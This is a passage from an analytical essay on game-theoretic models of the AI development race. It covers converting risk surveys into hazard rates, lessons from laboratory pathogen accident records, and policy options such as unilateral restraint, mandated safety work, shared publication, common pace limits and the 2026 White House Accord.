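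| Prize share of 0.25, κ unchanged | 49% | 12% | 6% |
| Safety research a quarter less productive, κ unchanged | 89% | 15% | 7% |
| Safety research twice as productive, κ unchanged | 44% | 7% | 4% |

The racing risk changes a great deal, but the joint risk changes very little. Some of Gan's other checks couldn't have changed the results. For example, when he varies the share of computing power that labs put into safety, he refits the yield of safety research each time, so every result stays the same.

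The joint risk looks robust partly because every row assumes that safety knowledge keeps growing and protects against all later systems. We can see what happens without this assumption by fitting the worked model to similar targets. Suppose that three racing developers face a 75% risk and take 18 months on average to reach either success or catastrophe. Fitting these targets with a discount rate of 3% a year requires c = 54 years and a loser's share of 0.40. The joint optimum then has a 42% risk, even though the developers take 14 years on average.

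In the worked model, halving the pace only halves the hazard for the same progress. In Gan's model, every eight months of learning halves the hazard from all later work. That assumption about learning accounts for the difference between 6% and 42%, which is larger than any change to the joint risk in the table.

### Turning a probability into a rate

Published risk estimates are usually total probabilities, but these models use a rate for each developer. Converting one to the other means turning the probability into a cumulative hazard with H = −ln(1 − P), dividing that by the number of developers, and spreading the result over the period of danger.

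A 40% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or 0.17 for each of three companies. Spread evenly over 18 months, that is 0.95% a month per company, which matches the roughly 1% a month in the AI Futures Project's example. If the regime stretched development to 30 months with the same total hazard, the rate would be 0.57% a month. If three quarters of the hazard came in the last three of the 18 months, the rate would be 0.3% a month for the first 15 months and 4.3% a month for the last three.

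Surveys give a very wide range of starting points. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, summarizes the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median is 5%, the mean is 16%, and the middle 90% of answers run from 0% to 70%. For three equally dangerous developers with a constant hazard:

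| Total probability | Cumulative hazard | Monthly rate per developer over 18 months | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (median answer) | 0.05 | 0.09% | 0.014% |
| 16% (mean answer) | 0.18 | 0.33% | 0.05% |
| 70% (top of the middle 90%) | 1.20 | 2.2% | 0.33% |
| 75% (Gan's baseline) | 1.39 | 2.6% | 0.39% |

The survey question sets no date, so the modeler must choose the period, and that choice changes the rate almost sevenfold here. The answers also reflect the caution and regulation the researchers expect, whereas a race model needs the danger at a given pace before anyone responds to it. Gan takes his 25% case from a forecast of AI takeover by 2100. He points out that the probability in his model should be higher than the forecast, because the model assumes a full-speed race while the forecast allows for other futures.

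A single probability can also average over two very different situations. Someone who says 16% may think there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and an 80% risk of catastrophe if it is. Over 18 months, that means a risk of 3% a month per developer if the technology is dangerous and zero if it isn't, so a constant 0.33% would be wrong in both cases.

Asking language models adds little evidence. Kauk put the same question to 241 of them and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The answers are probably so similar because the models share training data, including published surveys, so they are far from independent estimates.

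### What laboratory accidents can teach

Research on dangerous pathogens has accident records, and one laboratory's mistake could harm everybody, as one developer's could in these models. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) uses two US records from high-security laboratories. One had 4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. The other had 3 infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker-year.

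Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied these rates by a 5% to 60% chance that an infection with a transmissible flu strain would spread worldwide. This gave a pandemic risk of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year, or 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, since they would agree only if the average laboratory had a fifth of a full-time worker. They differ partly because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other security levels, whose infections Lipsitch and Inglesby did not count.

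The virologist Ron Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), used the first of those records to estimate the risk at his own laboratory. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he put the rate of viral infection at less than 1 in 70,000 person-years. He then divided by 10 for better containment and training, and reduced it further for vaccines and antiviral drugs. For the chance of onward spread, he divided by 100 because treated workers would shed less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by 2 because the virus was adapted to ferrets. With ten workers, he expected an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. Per worker, that rate is about two billion times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate.

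In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) objected that no data supported the factor of 10 and the factor of 100 for quarantine. They estimated that vaccines and drugs reduce a worker's infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100. The original infection rates also came partly from workers who already had such protection, so Fouchier had counted some of that protection twice.

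Multiplying the factors also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, the two together can't reduce the risk more than tenfold. The same problem arises when an AI developer multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards that all rely on one monitoring system.

Later estimates fall between these extremes. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites an assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that puts the risk of an accidental pandemic from such US research at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. Klotz (2015) thought it highly unlikely that all 30 laboratories in the field were as careful as Fouchier's. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a later estimate in which Klotz used a rate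 of 0.003 releases per laboratory-year. For 14 laboratories over five years, he put the chance of a release at 15.8% and the chance of a pandemic at about 2.5%.

A modeler can get more data by counting the steps that lead to a catastrophe. According to *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, Canadian laboratories reported 322 exposure incidents in that period, which led to nine infections and no onward spread. These counts are enough to estimate that just under 3% of incidents cause an infection, but they give a much less precise estimate of how often an infection spreads. Even if each infection had a 28% chance of spreading, there would be a 5% chance that none of the nine did.

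A count also needs a denominator to give a rate. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, report 71 incidents and a rate of 67.5 per 1,000 active licences, which other researchers can compare with another year. The 309 infections and escapes for 2000 to 2021 that *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites have no denominator. Counts can also be too low because events go unreported. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes an anonymous survey in Belgium that uncovered many previously unknown events and suggested about 1,000 possible ones a year.

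An AI hazard rate could be measured per developer-year, per unit of computing power or per hour of use. A rate per developer-year treats a small laboratory and a giant one as equally dangerous, while a rate per hour of use leaves out danger during training. The pathogen figures cannot be used directly as AI hazard rates because the technologies fail in different ways.

### What a clean record shows

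Lipsitch and Inglesby, in their reply to Fouchier, pointed out that zero events don't imply a zero rate. The upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the years of observation, because a cumulative hazard of 3 would leave only a 5% chance of seeing no events. For viral infections in the US record, that limit is 0.15% per laboratory-year. If three AI developers had each worked for five years without a catastrophe, the limit would be 20% a year for each developer.

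Even this limit assumes a constant hazard, and a safe early period is weaker evidence of safety if the hazard rises with capability. Suppose the technology is equally likely to be harmless or to have Gan's full-speed hazard, and the first year of the 18-month period passes without a catastrophe. If the hazard were constant, the chance that the technology is dangerous would fall from 50% to 28%, and the risk for the remaining six months would be about 10%. With Gan's rising hazard, the chance falls only to 46% and the remaining risk is 33%, not much below the 37.5% risk for the full 18 months at the start.

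Gan's period also begins only when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. His model has no hazard before then, so earlier years without a catastrophe would leave his 75% unchanged.

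## Reading policy off the model

A policy slows a race only if it changes how much a developer gains by finishing earlier or how much of the danger the developer takes into account. Some policies make the work safer without changing either, and developers then offset part of the improvement by speeding up. Gan's figures start from his baseline calibration, in which three racing labs face a 75% risk of catastrophe. They are useful for comparing policies within that scenario, but not for predicting the size of real effects.

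### Fewer or more developers

In Gan's model, the racing hurdle rises from 5.0% for two labs to 10.6% for four when he divides the industry's hazard by the number of labs. When he fixes each lab's hazard instead, the hurdle peaks at three labs.

This table gives the resulting paces and risks. The figures marked "about" are interpolations between Gan's published cases:

| Labs | Research share, hazard divided by N | Risk | Research share, hazard fixed per lab | Risk |
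|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% | about 35% | about 56% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% | about 43% | about 83% |
| 5 | 95% | 81% | about 35% | about 87% |

With a fixed hazard, labs slow down once there are more than three, but total risk keeps rising because each new lab adds more danger than the slower pace removes. Gan finds this rise in every case he calculates, from one lab to five, but doesn't prove that it must happen.

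Each new lab in this model brings its own computing power, which fits the entry of a new competitor, whereas a merger or breakup only redistributes existing resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry in which firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. In that model, spreading the pool over more firms shifts resources toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

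Their model also has a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from reaching AGI. Above it, they expect to lose but race anyway, because a rival's catastrophe would harm them even if they stayed out. Tan's two sides deploy at an expected loss for much the same reason.

The critical size also determines whether limits on computing power help. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. In a market above the critical size they also make catastrophe more likely, but in a smaller one they can lower the risk because firms can also spend more on safety. Dziuda suggests in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain.

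Polborn's 2025 model implies a different policy, because in it the danger depends only on the least restrained player and the risk is highest with two players. We need to know whether rivals' dangers add together before using any of these models to judge a merger.

The effect of adding a developer also depends on how it behaves. In the worked model, adding a fourth racer to the existing three raises the risk from 51% to 60%. If the fourth developer instead always works at a pace of 0.10, the risk falls slightly, from 51% to 49%, because the others have a little more to lose and slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that a cautious public project can improve the outcome in some markets.

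### One developer's restraint

If one of Gan's labs cuts its research share to the joint optimum of 0.06%, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%. Total risk falls to 57%. The same limit on all three labs would lower it to 6%, so one lab achieves 27% of the possible reduction. Less drastic restraint achieves a similar fraction:

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do |
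|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The 27% figure understates the effect of restraint. The lab in the first row achieves about 41% of the reduction in cumulative hazard, more than its one-third share of the industry, because its rivals slow down too. But the remaining hazard is large enough to make catastrophe more likely than not.

By Gan's formulas, the lab's restraint also lowers its own payoff by about a fifth and roughly doubles each rival's. The lab arrives about four years after its rivals and has roughly a 1% chance of winning the prize. If it cuts its share only to 10%, its payoff stays about the same, because the lower danger offsets its smaller chance of winning.

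When one lab slows down, its rivals don't always do the same. In Gan's model, labs respond to one another only through the contest for the prize. If one of three labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is more than three times what each lab keeps in any case. With five labs, the prize must be more than 15 times as large. A lab's pledge to slow down slightly could therefore make its rivals speed up when there are many of them.

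In the worked model, rivals adjust their pace to the danger. If one of three racing developers commits to a pace of 0.10, the race becomes safer and so worth more to the other two, which slow from 1.03 to 0.56. The risk of catastrophe falls from 51% to 34%. The committed developer's payoff rises from 0.33 to 0.35, and each rival's rises to 0.47.

The slow developer benefits from restraint here because it still gets half the prize when a rival wins. But its commitment has to be binding. Once the others have slowed to 0.56, the committed developer would do best to speed up to 0.68, and rivals that expect this have no reason to slow down as much. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a credible commitment can slow rivals and leave every firm better off.

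### Required safety work

Suppose a regulator makes every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety, five times the baseline share. In Gan's model, the labs respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 53.6%.

The faster race only partly explains this disappointing result. Five times as much computing power makes safety learning only about 1.6 times as fast, because half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power and the rest has diminishing returns. Interpolating between Gan's results gives a risk of about 46% if the labs kept their original pace. Speeding up cancels about a quarter of the improvement.

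At 75% research and 25% safety, the labs have nothing left for customers. Real companies would lose revenue, which Gan's payoff leaves out, so they would probably speed up less than the labs in the model.

Making safety research more productive has a similar effect. A 25% increase in its productivity would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace, but they raise their research share to 61%, which brings the risk back up to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, the labs' response offsets between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

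Developers in the worked model give back nearly all of it. The labs in Gan's model have a harder time speeding up, because extra computing power brings diminishing returns and they can't put more than 100% of their computing power into research.

A safety improvement can increase total risk through risk compensation, in which competitors take more risks because each one has become less dangerous. Stafford and colleagues find that when competitors are not yet using the riskiest versions of a technology, this effect can weaken or reverse the benefit of making those versions safer.

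In the earlier example with two versions of the technology, a state that keeps trying has an overall risk of 10% with the weaker version and 21% with the stronger one. If researchers cut the stronger version's risk per attempt from 20% to 15%, its overall risk falls to 16%, but a state that switches to it from the weaker version raises its own risk from 10% to 16%. Switching lowers that state's risk only if the stronger version's risk falls below 9.5% per attempt.

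These results apply to safety work that leaves developers free to choose their pace. A rule requiring a lab to pass a lengthy test before training its next system is different, because it also limits the lab's pace.

### Publishing every capability finding

If the labs in Gan's model publish all capability findings immediately, they all work from the same frontier, and each chooses the pace they would choose together. When one of three labs does a little more research, it gains no lead, and it saves a third of the time and adds a third of the danger that a joint increase would. It therefore weighs time saved against danger in the same proportion as the labs would together.

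Gan assumes that research has no private cost beyond its effect on the common frontier. If there is such a cost, labs may do less research than is best for them jointly and wait for their rivals' findings, as firms in Doraszelski's model do when they can imitate for free.

Delaying publication brings back part of the contest between labs. If labs publish after three months, a lab can be up to three months ahead, which improves its odds against a rival by up to 25% in Gan's baseline. This advantage is much smaller than that of a one-year lead, but it still rewards speed.

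Secrecy is a bigger problem. A lab that reads everyone else's findings but withholds its own benefits from their work without helping its rivals, so publication needs some form of enforcement. Checking how much computing power a lab uses for safety wouldn't be enough, because that doesn't reveal what its capability researchers have found.

Publication also helps foreign rivals. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower country gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's findings. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. By Gan's formulas, doubling the rate at which findings reach the follower would cut this to about nine months.

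In Stafford and colleagues' model, helping a follower catch up can raise or lower the shared risk, depending on how hostile the follower is and how far behind. A moderately hostile follower uses risky technology only after it catches up, so helping it is dangerous. A very hostile follower that is close behind already cuts corners on safety, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

### A common limit on pace

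A limit that applies equally to all labs doesn't change any lab's chance of winning, so for each lab the only downside of complying is the delay. The best common limit for Gan's labs is the joint optimum. If they will accept at most 12 months of delay, the best limit is a research share of 7.7%, which lowers the risk from 75% to 47%.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, contains no such limit. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and explains that "super intelligence" in the Accord's name means AI in general. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties.

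In December the companies agreed to form the team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

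In Gan's model the Accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. If the audits lead to more or better safety work, the risk falls, but the labs offset part of that reduction. Turning the Accord into law, which its text mentions as a possibility, would make the audits binding but still let each lab set its own pace.

The labs in Gan's model can't react to what they learn about one another, however, so the model leaves out one way audits could help. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back only if they find out soon enough what their rivals are doing, and auditors could tell them. But the Accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, and a report that only a company's own board reads can't reassure its rivals.

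On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something closer to a common limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), labs would agree on a series of capability limits and go beyond each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how accurately a model predicts text.

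This resembles pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where capability rises only as fast as safety allows. If all labs must wait at a limit until everyone's safeguards are ready, slower labs can catch up, and an early lead matters less. If each lab may instead continue as soon as its own safeguards pass, being first is still an advantage, so labs have a reason to work on safeguards but also to press for an easy test.

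The limits also need to begin early, since a pause late in Gan's baseline period adds danger.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily game it, and that it would encourage more reinforcement learning. In a hazard-rate model, the hazard depends on actual capability, so if labs can keep improving their systems without changing the score, the danger rises even when every lab obeys the limit.

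### Objections to a common limit

Enforcement is the most obvious difficulty. At the joint pace, every lab would gain by secretly speeding up while the others comply, so a voluntary pledge would not hold without monitoring and some penalty.

Monitoring a pause between countries also becomes harder over time. Gan finds that a pause can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes can reach the frozen frontier. In his example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later.

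The agreement in that example stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both countries extends it to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. If monitoring costs twice as much, there is no agreement. These durations depend on assumed national payoffs, but they suggest that a long pause needs cheap monitoring or a limit on the growth of computing power. For comparison, the AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause with chip counts and data center inspections.

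*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fee instead of a limit. An intermediary would arrange for labs to share computing power and data, and charge them for the extra risk of catastrophe that their faster progress creates. Labs that cheated would lose access to future deals, which would give them a reason to comply if sharing is worth much more to them than the fee. But setting the fee requires an estimate of the hazard, which nobody has measured.

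A second objection is that competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Gan points to US Justice Department guidance under which qualifying joint ventures and standards work get a "rule of reason" review, which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. He argues for distinguishing agreements on research pace and safety from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. A law firm he cites says that even the Accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. A limit set by law would at least not depend on the companies agreeing among themselves.

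A common limit may also protect incumbents. If all labs slow down equally, the leader stays ahead. Established companies could use safety rules to keep newcomers out. In the worked model, excluding one of three racing developers raises the payoff of the other two from 0.33 to 0.47, even if neither accepts any limit of its own.

The case for having fewer developers is respectable. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) reports the argument that a small number are easier to monitor, and considers monopoly by a responsible developer preferable to breakneck competition. It also warns that investments by large technology companies may weaken the safety priorities of the labs they fund.

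Support from incumbents doesn't show that a rule is merely protectionist. In the worked model, all three developers earn more at the joint pace (0.56 each) than by racing. Bueno de Mesquita similarly says in the University of Chicago article that firms may favor common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A better test is whether the rule would slow the incumbents themselves. A rule could also exempt developers whose systems are well below the dangerous level, so that newcomers can catch up.

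Finally, a slower pace delays the benefits of the technology. In Gan's baseline, the joint optimum delays the technology by 51 months and raises the chance of survival from 25% to 94%. This delay is worthwhile unless the benefits lose more than about 2.6% of their value each month. The 12-month limit is easier to justify because it is worthwhile unless the benefits lose more than about 6% a month.

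The objection is stronger if the technology is less dangerous. With a full-speed risk of 25%, the joint optimum adds about 30 months and raises survival from 75% to 96%. That delay is not worthwhile if the benefits lose more than about 0.8% of their value a month, or 10% a year. For someone seriously ill who needs a treatment that only the new technology could provide, the benefits may well lose value faster than that. But these calculations treat a catastrophe only as the loss of the technology's benefits. If a catastrophe would also kill people who could have lived without the technology, a longer delay is easier to justify.
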